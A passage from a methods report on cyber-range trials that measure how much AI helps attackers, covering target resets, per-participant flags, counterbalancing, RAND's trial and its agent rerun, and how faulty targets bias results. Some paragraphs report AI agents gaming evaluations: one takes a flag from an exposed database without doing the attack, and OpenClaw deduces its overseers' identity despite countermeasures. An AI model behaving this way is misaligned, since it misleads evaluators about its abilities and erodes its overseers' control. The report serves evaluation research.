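These figures come from scans run after Nakata and Otsuka repaired the containers. The first scans missed several weaknesses because some services had not started or had the wrong settings. The study therefore shows that a careful team can reproduce most of these weaknesses in containers, but it does not show that copying the files is enough.

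Containers share the operating system's core with the machine they run on, so the researchers advise against using them for attacks on that core. They also found that a container without limits could use up the physical machine's memory and slow down everything else on it. The study's practice systems did not form a Windows domain, so the results provide little evidence about the kind of company network described earlier.

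### Attacking the target before the participant does

A reference attack tests whether the parts of a network work together. The evening before a session, staff can restore the participant's network, wait until its services respond, and run the attack script. They record which flags it collects and how long each step takes. Then they restore the network again, because the attack leaves files and log entries and may crash something.

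The participant therefore gets a fresh copy that nobody has attacked, but it hasn't been fully tested. The reference attack reveals faults that return with every restore, such as a wrong password in the baseline, but it can miss one-off faults, such as a service that fails to start the next morning. After the second restore, staff can run lighter checks that leave few traces, such as confirming that each service responds and that the clocks agree.

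Lighter checks cannot replace running the attack itself. Jiang and colleagues examined 200 of their automatically designed ranges, and 190 passed a check that all machines and services were running. The AI agent completed the planned attack on only 89 ranges at the first attempt, and further attempts brought the total to 120. With the simpler check alone, the team would have accepted 70 ranges on which the agent had not completed the attack.

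These were 200 new designs, so copies of one tested network should fail far less often. The agent also caused some of the failures, since a different AI model completed 12 of the 150 rejected ranges it was given. A fixed script is better than an agent for comparing copies, because a change in its result is more likely to come from the target.

The script should also get its information from the same clues as participants. If it already contains the administrator's password, it will succeed on a copy where the note with that password is missing, but a participant will not. Having the script read the password from the note checks that the note is there and that the password works. If the script automatically repeats a failed step, staff should record the failure, since a person may conclude after one error that the route does not work.

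### How reliable is a path, and how many checks show it?

Suppose an attack path has eight steps, and each works 98 per cent of the time on a freshly restored copy. If the steps fail independently, the chance that the whole path works is

0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 (eight times) = 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85.

In a trial with 20 participants, about three would face a broken path on average, and the chance that all 20 paths work would be 4 per cent. Each step would have to work about 99.4 per cent of the time for the path to work 95 per cent of the time.

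The steps may not fail independently. If a single cause, such as a slow domain controller, makes them all fail together, the path could work up to 98 per cent of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same session, the failures add up to 16 per cent and the path works 84 per cent of the time, so 85 per cent is close to the worst case.

If staff run the reference attack 30 times and it succeeds every time, the path could still fail sometimes. With a 10 per cent failure rate, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Statisticians usually report the failure rate at which that many successes in a row would have a 5 per cent chance, which here is 9.5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of successful runs gives a quick approximation.

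Thirty checks would probably catch a failure in the eight-step path in the first example, since a path that works 85 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all of them. To show with the same confidence that a path fails less than 2 per cent of the time, staff need 149 checks without a failure, and for 1 per cent they need 299. At an hour each, 299 checks take more than 12 days on one copy.

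The checks must also resemble the real sessions for the calculation to hold. Thirty successful checks overnight on an idle server are weak evidence that sessions will work in an afternoon when 20 participants are sharing it. Staff should run some checks on every server, with all the other networks running.

### Routes that the designers did not plan

Jiang and colleagues point out that a successful attack proves that one route exists but doesn't rule out others. Those other routes may differ between copies of the network.

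Suppose the designers forgot to remove an old file-sharing service from the mail server, and a race condition means it starts on only 12 of the 20 clones. A participant who finds it can skip four steps of the planned path. The reference attack doesn't use the service, so it succeeds on all 20 clones and doesn't reveal the difference.

Some unplanned routes lead outside the simulated company. The instructions to the AI agents in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) disallow results obtained through the container system or the hypervisor, which are part of the range's infrastructure. Such a rule helps with scoring, but the operators still have to close these routes.

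Staff can look for differences by scanning every copy from the same starting point and comparing the lists of services that respond. When a participant finds an unplanned route, staff can also write a second script that follows it and run that script on a restored copy of every participant's network. If the script fails on some copies, those participants never had that route, and staff can count how many of them were in each arm.

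## Different flags and passwords for each participant: picoCTF and the ReSCIND studies

If all 20 participants in a trial attack exact copies of one network, they all look for the same flags. One of them can send a flag to another, who submits it without having reached the host. If a participant with AI sent a flag to an unassisted participant, the measured uplift would shrink, because the unassisted participant would get credit for the other's work.

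Operators can prevent this by putting different flags on otherwise identical networks. They can also vary the passwords, addresses and files, which makes sharing even harder but may make some targets easier than others.

### Copied flags in picoCTF

picoCTF is an online hacking competition for school students, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Burket, Chapman and colleagues (2015) describe how the organizers used individual flags in 2014, when 3,185 eligible teams competed for 12 days. For ten of the 66 challenges, they generated 100 versions each and assigned them to teams at random.

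One of the ten was a cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. For each version, a program made up a new flag, added it to the words "the secret passphrase is" and encrypted the text with one of 26 shifts, picked at random. A team that submitted the flag from a version it had never received had probably copied it.

The teams made 127,412 submissions to the ten challenges, and 1,081 (under 1 per cent) contained a flag from another version. But these came from 460 teams, 14 per cent of the total. If repeated attempts by the same team on the same challenge are counted once, there were 530 cases, and the team later solved the challenge in 68 per cent of them.

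Burket and colleagues traced three quarters of the cases to a likely source. Most of these flags came from another team at the same school, and the rest had appeared in public. Five days into the competition, one player began posting solution videos on YouTube, and teams with other versions then submitted one of the flags far more often. Individual flags also helped the organizers identify who had leaked them, so they could usually contact the player and have the flags removed.

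The method misses some copying, since two teams had a one in 100 chance of receiving the same version. It can also raise false alarms. The challenge with the most cases, 165, used the titles of Disney songs as flags. The decrypted text had no spaces, but teams in these cases were four times as likely to type the title with them. This suggested to the researchers that the answers had spread by word of mouth, though a team that guessed a famous song would also have typed the spaces. A challenge whose flag included 40 random characters had only three cases.

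Most picoCTF players were beginners, and many played in class alongside other teams. Paid professionals who attack alone from home probably share fewer answers, but a trial that recruits novices from one university would have much the same problem as picoCTF.

### A flag for each participant and each step

picoCTF calculated most of its flags from the version number and a secret belonging to the challenge, so the server could work out the right answer without looking it up. A trial can do the same with the participant's number.

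Before the trial, staff generate a long random key and store it on the scoring server, outside the range. A program then combines the key, the participant's number and the number of the step in a keyed hash function. This is a calculation whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. For participant 7 and step 3, the flag is

flag = H(key, "participant 7, step 3")

where H is the hash function. The program might keep 16 characters of the output, such as 9c41e07ab25d8f36. Nobody can work out one flag from another without the key. A trial with 20 participants and eight steps needs 160 flags, and 16 characters of this kind allow about 18 billion billion, so nobody will hit on another participant's flag by luck.

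A script writes each participant's flags to the hosts after each restore, because flags saved in the baseline would be the same in every clone. The script then reads the flags back to check them. It should also give the flag files the same dates as the files around them, or participants could find the flags by looking for the newest files.

When participant 7 submits a flag for step 3, the scoring server repeats the calculation. If the result matches the flag, the server records the step and the time. If not, it compares the submission with the other 159 flags. If it matches one that belongs to another participant, the server gives no credit and logs the submission with the time and both participants' numbers. The participant sees the same "incorrect" message as for any wrong answer. Telling participants in advance that their flags differ would discourage copying, but those who cooperated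 anyway would know not to submit each other's flags.

Staff should test the scoring as well as the target. In one picoCTF challenge, an error in the scoring program cut off the last letter of any flag that ended in t or d, which affected about one version in 13. The organizers had solved several versions by hand in advance without noticing the error. Testing five random versions would miss such an error two times in three, and staff would have to test 38 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. With only 20 participants, staff can run the reference attack on every target and submit all the flags it collects.

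An entry in the log doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments*, used individual answers for homework in a security course with 207 students. Each student started a small network of virtual machines, and the software set it up with values calculated from an identifier such as the student's email address. Three students submitted an answer that belonged to someone else:

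- One submitted a number 90 seconds before another student submitted it correctly, and said it was random. This was probably copying.
- One had borrowed a classmate's laptop, with the classmate's network already running on it, according to both students.
- One typed "asd", three neighbouring letters on the keyboard, in response to a practice question.

In an uplift trial, if participant 8 submits participant 7's flag, it may also mean that the staff forgot to reset the network between them. If the session number were added to the calculation, the staff could also tell when someone submits a flag from the first day on the second day.

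A correct flag shows that it came from the participant's own target, but not that the participant worked out how to get it alone. One student in the security course admitted sharing the steps of a task, though not the answer, with a roommate. Vykopal and colleagues therefore also looked for students who had been implausibly fast. Three finished a task in 58 seconds, when just carrying out the actions, without reading or thinking, took 45. This check would be unfair in an uplift trial, because AI may make people that fast. If staff excluded suspiciously quick results, most of the successes they removed would come from the assisted arm.

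### When random values change the difficulty

Individual flags leave the difficulty of the attack unchanged, but they don't stop participants from sharing an administrator's password. Someone who gets the password from a friend can skip half the attack path and still collect valid flags. Individual passwords prevent this, but staff have to change each one on the domain controller, in the note where the participant is supposed to find it, and in the script of the simulated employee who uses it. If they miss one, they may break the path.

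Random passwords can also differ in how hard they are to guess. Suppose the attack path requires participants to guess a password with a program that tries 1,000 entries a second from a list of common passwords. The program would find the 1,000th password on the list in one second, but it would take about 2.8 hours to reach the 10 millionth, which is more than a third of an eight-hour session.

If ten of the 20 participants are randomly given a slow password and the other ten a fast one, one arm or the other gets at least seven of the slow passwords about 18 per cent of the time. When the split is seven to three, participants in the arm with seven slow passwords wait an average of 1.1 hours longer for the password than those in the other arm.

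A generator can also produce a version with no puzzle. One picoCTF challenge encrypted a message by combining each character with a secret number from 0 to 255. One of the 100 versions used 0, which leaves every character unchanged, so players could read the flag without decrypting it. Most versions received about ten wrong answers for every right one, but this one received more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. The letter-shifting cipher should have had the same flaw, although Burket and colleagues don't mention it. One of the 26 possible shifts leaves every letter unchanged, so about four of the 100 versions were probably not encrypted.

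Vykopal and colleagues restricted their random values to avoid such accidents. One password was a number from 1300 to 2000, excluding 1337, which is hacker slang that students might have guessed. That leaves 700 possibilities, so even at ten guesses a second, the last password tried takes only about 70 seconds longer to find than the first. The network port, the numbered channel on which a service accepts connections, varied more widely, from 1500 to 65000. Unless the user asks for more, the scanning program nmap checks only about 1,000 common ports, some of which fall in that range. A few students may therefore have found their service with a standard scan, while the rest had to realize that they needed to scan more ports.

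Addresses, which Tularosa's designers kept the same within each condition, can make a bigger difference. At six minutes per host, a participant who works through 40 hosts in order reaches the last one almost four hours after the first. People tend to work through a list in order. *SaikoCTF* (Denker, Tinnel and colleagues, 2025) reports on online hacking competitions in which one challenge asked participants to choose among folders on the screen, to test whether they preferred folders belonging to teams or to individuals. But 72 per cent of them went from left to right.

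File names have a similar effect, and one experiment used them as a defence. In *CIRCE Study 3*, Guarino, Bhat and colleagues (2025) told 34 experienced attackers what kind of data to steal. In one condition, the researchers gave the real files unexpected names and added plausible decoys, and attackers tended to take fewer of the real files. A generator that called the payroll "salaries" on one network and "misc_old" on another would unintentionally add part of this defence to the second network.

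A reference attack may not reveal such differences, because it follows the right route from the start. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote 16 small programming challenges in many ways while keeping the weakness the same, and checked that the original solution still worked. They gave these versions to 13 configurations of AI models. The average score was 96 per cent on versions with changed names and meaningless comments, 64 per cent on versions that combined useless loops, conditions, functions and comments, and 28 per cent on versions with encrypted text and compressed code.

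These were programming puzzles rather than networks, and Honarvar and colleagues did not test people. But the result suggests that a change may affect people and AI systems differently, which is another risk for an uplift trial. A folder of documents in Portuguese could delay an unassisted participant for an hour but barely slow an AI system, so the measured uplift would depend on which participants got that folder.

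### Equal sets, balanced across the arms

Trial designers can limit these differences by choosing each value from a set of similar ones. For the guessed password, they might take 20 words from positions 1,000 to 2,000 on the list, so that the program finds any of them within two seconds. Participants may use other lists, so designers should look up the words in all the common ones. They can also put the weak host somewhere in the middle third of the addresses and give important files equally informative names.

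Some differences will remain, so the designers should also balance the versions across the arms. With ten participants in each arm, they can prepare five versions and give each one to two people per arm. If the third version takes an hour longer, it delays two participants in each arm, and the comparison stays fair. With 20 versions, one for each person, nobody could tell whether a participant was slow because the network was difficult or because the participant was weak.

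Several people then have the same passwords and addresses, but each can still have their own flags. Changing only the flags is simpler if the designers aren't worried about shared passwords. Varying the network makes sense if each participant attacks more than once, or if researchers want to sample several networks.

### SRI's paired challenges

ReSCIND, a research programme funded by IARPA, studies whether defenders can exploit attackers' cognitive biases. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists more than 20 studies, including the GAMBiT experiments. Two of the programme's teams, from the research institute SRI and the company Charles River Analytics, had each participant attack both with and without a psychological trick in place. Comparing each participant with themselves removes much of the effect of differences in skill. But a target is no longer new to someone who has already attacked it,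 so both teams built pairs of different but supposedly equivalent targets.

*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) describes one of SRI's pairs of challenges, which about 70 people attempted at security conferences in Bangkok and Turin. Each challenge was a website with two pages, only one of which had a weakness. To lure attackers to the safe page, the trick used a log file in which that page appeared far more often than the weak one. The design was counterbalanced, so one group faced challenge A without the trick and challenge B with it, while the other group faced A with the trick and B without it.

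Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose A takes 60 minutes and B takes 40, and the trick adds ten minutes to either.

| | Challenge A | Challenge B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Without the trick: 60 minutes | With the trick: 50 minutes |
| Group 2 | With the trick: 70 minutes | Without the trick: 40 minutes |

With groups of equal size, the average is 60 minutes with the trick and 50 without it, so the difference is the correct ten minutes. If everyone had been in group 1, the trick would have seemed to save ten minutes. If group 1 had ten people and group 2 had 30, a simple average over all the sessions would give 65 minutes with the trick and 45 without it, doubling the apparent effect.

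SRI's two challenges were far from equal. Hitaj and colleagues modelled the time participants spent on the weak page and calculated a z-score (the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty) for each influence. The z-score was 4.7 for the trick and 32.1 for the choice of challenge. They suggest that their participants varied more than expected, but that variation can't explain much of the difference between the challenges, because mostly the same people attempted both.

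Their other explanation is more convincing. In challenge B, both groups got a log file, and the one for participants without the trick was filled with irrelevant entries. In challenge A, only the group with the trick got a log file, so the trick also gave them extra information. Counterbalancing cancels a constant difference in difficulty, but the two challenges still make different comparisons. Everyone also seems to have attempted A before B, so practice may account for part of the difference.

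The SRI team used pairs again in four online competitions in 2025. Denker and colleagues report that in the log-file challenges, the time people spent on the weak page again differed by version, and the difference was statistically significant. The effect of the trick, tested on 170 participants, narrowly missed significance.

An uplift trial could also have each participant attack one target with AI and another without it, but people who start with AI may learn methods from it that they use in the second session. Suppose AI saves 30 minutes, and half of that saving persists when people later work without it. The measured uplift is then 30 minutes for people who start without AI and 15 minutes for those who start with it. If the trial is counterbalanced, so that half the participants start with AI and half without, the average is 22.5 minutes, which is still too low because the carryover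 occurs in only one of the two orders. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only the first sessions, but they then lose half the data.

### Charles River's four networks per study

The Charles River team built full company networks instead of single websites. For each study, they made two versions of a scenario, each with and without the psychological trick, for a total of four networks. Each study had 34 participants, who each attacked twice. In the study with the hidden files, participants had an hour per session and looked for financial records in one version and personnel records in the other.

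Guarino and colleagues filled the networks with different documents generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model they ran on their own hardware. The model first described each file, including its type, size and supposed origin, and then wrote the contents. The files included the targets, related documents that could distract an attacker, and general clutter. Some of the output contained blanks to fill in or labels such as "data 1", so the team used software to check the format and prompt the model again when the format was wrong. Once a scenario was designed, two developers could build most of it in two to four weeks.

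The team also sent participants hints at set times, disguised as messages from teammates, so that slower attackers would reach the part of the network where the trick was. Hints reduce the effect of an unexpectedly hard version, but in an uplift trial they would also give the unassisted arm some of the help that AI is supposed to provide.

Guarino and colleagues checked whether the order of the versions affected the results. They found no effect in three of the first four studies. In the remaining study, they found a small but significant difference in one of five performance measures. That study's two versions had different vulnerable services, so one may well have been harder. But the team used about five measures per study, or about 20 in all, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold one significant difference would be expected by chance.

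The absence of an order effect is also only weak evidence that the versions were equally difficult. If the team compared 17 people who started with one version to 17 who started with the other, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation. If the time people need to reach a server has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the test would probably miss a difference of ten minutes, a sixth of the session.

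A more direct test would compare the two versions without the trick and report the difference in difficulty with its margin of error. The researchers would decide beforehand how large a difference they could accept, perhaps five minutes, and call the versions equivalent only if the whole margin of error fell within that limit. This takes many more than 34 people, but they needn't all be experts the trial will need later, as long as the others find the same things difficult as the experts do.

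## The RAND trial for the UK AI Security Institute and its rerun with AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to test whether AI helps attackers, whereas most of the experiments described so far tested ways of slowing them down. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND later gave the same challenges to AI agents, which solved all of them. One agent built on work that another had left on the target.

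### Eight hours with a chatbot

Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to AI and assigned the others to control groups. The skill tiers ranged from novices to technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The challenges covered network operations, taking control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting weaknesses. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions, and one chain was easier than the other two.

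The assisted arm used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models worked as chatbots, so they could suggest commands, but participants had to run them. Participants had eight hours.

Novices with AI completed the easiest chain 18 percentage points more often than novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues describe the estimates for completing a chain as generally statistically insignificant, meaning chance alone could easily produce differences this large.

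RAND's summary of the trial gives no margins of error and no numbers for each tier, but an invented example shows how wide the margins probably are. Suppose each arm had 40 novices, and 15 finished with AI and eight without. The difference is 17.5 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error from minus 2 to plus 37. Suppose also that 22 of 40 technical participants finished with AI and 20 of 40 without, a difference of 5 points. The gap between the two tiers is then 12.5 points, with a margin from minus 17 to plus 42. RAND is therefore right to claim only "limited evidence" that AI helps novices more. In this example, the novices' gain amounts to seven more people finishing, so a few faulty targets could create or hide it.

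The failures on the harder chains limit how much the chatbots can have helped people complete them. If two of 78 assisted participants completed such a chain, the true completion rate for people like them is probably below 8 per cent. In that case, the chatbots can't have raised the rate by more than 8 percentage points, provided the targets worked. But completion rates don't show whether AI helped people get partway through a chain.

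RAND also compared how fast people finished. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were statistically insignificant too, and they can mislead because they leave out everyone who failed. Suppose the eight novices who finished without AI took four hours each, and eight equally able novices with AI took two. Suppose also that the other seven who finished with AI would have failed without it, and took five hours each. The average time with AI is then 3.4 hours, so AI appears to make people only 1.2 times as fast, although it doubled the speed of those who could have finished without it.

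A third result, on partial progress, is that the uplift for novices was largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than helping equally with every task. That is plausible, but the uplift would also shrink along the chain if the later parts of the targets worked less reliably. All three results are called "uplift" but measure different things, which is one reason why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the word as its main term.

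The AI systems also refused at least one request from half of the assisted participants, and 40 per cent of those participants (about 16 people, or a fifth of the arm) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the effect of AI with its safeguards on. The completion figures don't distinguish a participant whose model refused to help from one whose target stopped responding. The chat records can identify refusals, but identifying an unresponsive target requires records of the target.

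### What a reader would need to know about the targets

RAND's summary doesn't cover how staff hosted the targets, copied them, reset them or checked them, and it mentions no technical faults. To judge whether the two arms attacked equivalent targets, a reader would need answers to these questions:

- Did each participant have a separate copy of every target, or did several people attack the same machines?
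- Did both arms use the same servers, with the same number of targets running on each?
- When did staff reset a target, and could participants ask for a reset or do it themselves?
- Did any software on the targets change between September and January?
- How often did staff run a reference attack, and which steps failed?
- How many sessions had a fault, in which arm and at which question?
- Did people who lost time to a fault get it back, or did the researchers exclude them?

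Whether the targets were reset between participants matters most for the easiest chain, because it is the only one that a fair number of people completed. If participants shared targets, a successful attacker could have made that chain easier for the next person, or broken it. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, but people attempting them could still have inherited partial progress or damage from earlier participants.

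Version numbers would make several of these answers easy to report. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists "versioned evaluation infrastructure" among the field's emerging solutions. If staff give the targets a new version number after every change and record the number for each session, they can later check whether one arm had more sessions on the old version than the other.

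### The rerun with Claude Code

In April 2026, the available models were much better than those in the trial, and RAND retested the challenges with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets an AI model run commands itself. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 for all the challenges combined. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person monitored the runs and stepped in when a process stopped responding without ending.

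The rerun served as a reference attack, carried out after the human trial. It showed that the harder chains could be solved, so the human participants didn't fail because the design was impossible. However, it can't show that each participant's own copy worked the previous autumn. The summary also doesn't specify whether the agents attacked saved copies of the original targets or newly built ones.

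RAND concludes that people with no expertise can now solve these challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. This is likely, but no novices took part in the rerun, and a novice might not notice that a process had hung. The comparison with the trial also isn't randomized. In the rerun, the models were newer, they worked as agents instead of chatbots, and the researchers operated them.

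These differences make it hard to say what caused the improvement, but a few slow or broken targets could not produce one this large. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains without AI, so if even half of a new group of novices completed them with Claude Code, the uplift would be almost 50 percentage points.

The help with hung processes matters more when researchers compare AI models, because a person who steps in whenever a run looks stuck may wait two minutes with one model and ten with the next. Meta's benchmark uses fixed limits instead. By default, the software waits at most five minutes for a command's output, because some commands never finish, such as a program that waits for more typing. It also limits each model to 100 turns. Researchers can change both limits, but they can apply the same settings to every model.

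RAND suggests that challenges of this kind may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong AI systems, and that tests should include defenders who detect and respond to attacks. Larger ranges have since also become too easy. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the UK institute had built.

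Adding defenders makes it harder to give everyone the same target. RAND notes that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. A person who defends 20 networks in a row will also learn from the early attacks, so later participants face a better defender. The automated defenders in the Crate experiments avoid this because operators can start them in the same state every time.

### When one attacker inherits another's work

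In the rerun, one AI model built on the progress of another, which RAND calls a "piggy-back" attack and considers a warning for real companies. For example, a company might discover an intruder and delete the intruder's tools but overlook an extra administrator account. An AI agent that breaks in later may find the account and finish sooner than agents do in tests on clean systems. Investigators would also find it harder to work out which attacker did what.

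The same event is carry-over in a measurement. The second model's time and cost no longer describe an attack on the original target, because part of the work was already done. Several of RAND's results could be affected:

- The total cost of under 20 dollars leaves out whatever the second model saved.
- A comparison between the models would favour the one that went second.
- A comparison with the human participants would favour the agent if the humans had started from clean targets.
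- If the first model had got stuck and the second continued from there, neither would have solved that challenge alone.

The last possibility is the most serious, but it concerns a single observed case. RAND's general finding would probably hold even if the agents had needed two attempts on one challenge.

The error depends on which model goes first. Suppose two models are equally good, and each needs 50 minutes on a clean target but only 20 on one that the other has already attacked. If model A always goes first, model B looks two and a half times as fast. If the researchers choose the order at random over many runs, both models average 35 minutes. The comparison is then fair, but both models look 15 minutes faster than they are on a clean target.

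In an uplift trial, the order can change the result even more. Suppose that 40 per cent of assisted participants and 20 per cent of unassisted ones would complete an attack on a clean target, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points. Two people attack each target, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the target isn't reset in between. If the morning attacker succeeds, the traces they leave raise the afternoon attacker's chance of success by 30 percentage points.

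| Who attacks when | Success with AI | Success without AI | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a clean target | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Assisted in the morning, unassisted in the afternoon | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
| Unassisted in the morning, assisted in the afternoon | 46% | 20% | 26 points |
| Random assignment in both sessions | 44.5% | 24.5% | 20 points |

Random assignment measures the uplift correctly here only because the traces help both arms equally. If they raised the chance of success by 40 points for people with AI and 20 for people without it, the measured uplift would be 23 points. The extra three points would reflect a real ability to use someone else's attack, but the trial didn't set out to measure that ability.

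AI may well help more with traces, since it can read through many files and logs quickly. In April 2026, UK AISI described a test in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent found out the institute's name, deduced the identity of one of the human operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place. The test shows that an agent can piece together earlier activity from what it finds around it, but not how much such information would change a score, because OpenClaw wasn't attacking a target in a trial.

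Researchers could study piggy-back attacks by recreating the accident on purpose. They would prepare two versions of the network, one clean and one with a fixed set of traces, such as an extra account and a folder of tools, and randomly assign each attacker an unused copy of one version. The difference in time or success would measure how much the traces help, and comparing people with and without AI would show whether the traces help one arm more.

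### What resets remove

The right kind of reset depends on what the earlier attacker left behind. Staff can reboot the machines, restore them from a snapshot or rebuild them from code.

| What the attacker left | Reboot | Restore of the whole network | Fresh build |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts, extra permissions and changed passwords | Stay | Removes them | Removes them |
| Tools, notes and copied files | Mostly stay; some systems empty temporary folders | Removes them | Removes them |
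| Changed settings, such as an opened firewall or a program set to start automatically | Stay, and the program starts again | Removes them | Removes them |
| Running programs and open connections | Ends them, unless something restarts them | Removes them | Removes them |
| A crashed service | Usually starts it again, unless its files are damaged | Repairs it if it worked in the baseline | Repairs it if the build works |
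| Entries in the target's logs | Mostly stay | Removes them | Removes them |
| Any of these, saved in the baseline by mistake | As in the rows above | Brings them back | Removes them, if the build doesn't use the saved machines |
| Files on the attacker's own machine, or an AI agent's saved notes | Stay | Stay, unless staff reset these too | Stay, unless staff reset these too |

A reboot therefore repairs some of the damage an attacker did but keeps much of the attacker's progress, which makes it a poor reset between participants. If staff rebooted a server because a service had crashed, the next participant might get a server that appeared to work perfectly but still had the previous participant's administrator account on it.

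Staff who clean up by hand can accidentally make the network easier for the next participant to attack. For example, they may delete the extra account and the tools but overlook a firewall rule that the attacker changed. The next participant can then directly reach a server that others could reach only through two other hosts. A restore avoids this because staff don't need to know what the attacker changed.

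The last row covers information as well as files. An administrator's password saved in an agent's notes still works after a restore, and after a fresh build unless the build creates new passwords. Researchers who test an agent repeatedly therefore have to delete its notes and start a new conversation for each attempt. They can't erase a person's memory, so someone who has already attacked a network needs a different one next time.

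Some traces are in systems that the operators did not consider part of the target. SC Media reports on a study in which an AI agent found an exposed database in the testing environment. The database contained the flag and information about the running agents, and the agent submitted the flag. Restoring the target machines would have left that database untouched. The agent would also have scored a success without completing the attack, so staff need to check how a participant got a flag as well as whether it is correct.

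### Using each target once

The simplest remedy is to use each pair of attacking and target machines only once, so that both start in "a known good state", as Meta recommended in its 2024 benchmark instructions.

This is necessary because the benchmark gives the AI model a password for an ordinary account on the target, a Windows server. That account can write to two shared folders, one of which contains a text file with a clue. A model that makes no further progress can still alter the clue or leave files where the next model will look. Retiring the attacking machine at the same time is just as important, because it can download tools from the internet and may keep them, along with a history of the commands the model ran. The two machines can't reach any others on their private network, so one pair can't leave traces on another.

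A single-use target can be a new clone of a saved network, which gives the next participant the same starting state as restoring the old copy would. If staff forget to restore a used network, the next participant starts on it, and if nobody notices, the result is misleading. But if they forget to create a new clone, and the software never assigns an old one twice, the participant has no target and asks for help, which delays the trial by a few minutes.

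If all of RAND's 157 participants had attempted all three chains, using each target only once would have required 471 targets. The targets would not have had to run at the same time, and with copy-on-write disks each clone would have stored only its own changes. Staff could also have kept those changes after the session. If a participant reported that a login had failed or a server had disappeared, staff could then have examined the target's disks as that participant had left them.

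Using each target only once, as recommended, prevents carry-over between attackers but doesn't guarantee that new targets match. Meta's instructions name exact starting images for both machines, but the people running the benchmark then install tools, create accounts and change settings. The Windows server can also connect to the internet, so a server that runs for a week before its test may download updates that a newer server doesn't have. Staff therefore still have to check each new pair of machines before using it.

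## How much unequal targets change the measured effect of AI

Suppose a trial has 80 people in each arm. If every target works, 20 per cent of unassisted participants and 38 per cent of assisted ones will break into the network, so AI adds 18 percentage points. RAND's novices showed a difference of the same size on the easiest chain. With the hypothetical numbers, we can calculate how far faulty targets would move the result and how many more participants would make up for the added noise.

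### Faults and success rates

Even with perfect targets, the trial would rarely measure exactly 18 points, because every group of 160 people performs a little differently. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. If the success rates are u without AI and a with it, and each arm has n people, the standard error of the difference is

√[(u(1 − u) + a(1 − a)) / n] = √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 80] ≈ 0.070,

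or 7.0 percentage points. About 95 per cent of such trials would measure a difference within two standard errors of the true one, so between 4 and 32 points.

Now suppose that faults make a share f of the unassisted arm's targets unsolvable, and a share g of the assisted arm's. On average, the trial will measure a difference of

a(1 − g) − u(1 − f).

| What happens to the targets | Success without AI | Success with AI | Measured difference | Standard error | Chance of a statistically significant result |
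|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them work | 20% | 38% | 18 points | 7.0 | 73% |
| 10% are unsolvable in both arms | 18% | 34.2% | 16.2 points | 6.8 | 66% |
| 10% have a fault that people with AI can work around | 18% | 38% | 20 points | 6.9 | 82% |
| Heavier automated scanning breaks 15% of assisted and 5% of unassisted targets | 19% | 32.3% | 13.3 points | 6.8 | 50% |

Faults that are equally common in both arms still shrink the difference between them, because the assisted arm has more successes to lose. If faults remove 10 per cent of successes, the assisted arm loses three of its 30 and the unassisted arm loses fewer than two of its 16. Assisted participants succeed 1.9 times as often with or without these faults, so the ratio is worth reporting as well as the difference.

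The difference grows to 20 points if AI helps people get around a fault, for example by suggesting another way in when a login service hasn't started. Some of the extra two points may be real uplift, since company networks have broken services too. But the size of the increase depends on how carefully the staff built the range, so a trial of the same AI on better-maintained targets would measure a smaller difference.

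Scanning distorts the estimate most. AI makes it easy to run many automated scans at once, which may overload a server. In the example, 12 assisted and four unassisted participants lose their targets this way, and the trial has only an even chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), whose paper *From Controlled to the Wild* describes a method for testing AI hacking agents, warn against treating a non-significant result from a small study as evidence of no difference.

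The standard errors barely change from one case to the next, so researchers could not tell from the results that unequal targets had distorted the measured effect. Even the largest distortion, 4.7 points, is smaller than the standard error, and recruiting more people would not remove the distortion.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. To have an 80 per cent chance of meeting it, the invented trial would need about 163 people per arm if all the targets worked, and about 280 if scanning broke them at the rates in the table.

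### Differences in completion time

Researchers may also compare how long people take, for instance to reach a first server that nearly everyone reaches. They usually analyse the logarithm of the time, because a weak attacker or a slow target tends to multiply the time instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. On a log scale, each participant's result is the sum of four parts:

log time = average + effect of AI + effect of the person + effect of the target.

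If staff assign targets at random, the person's effect and the target's are independent, so their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

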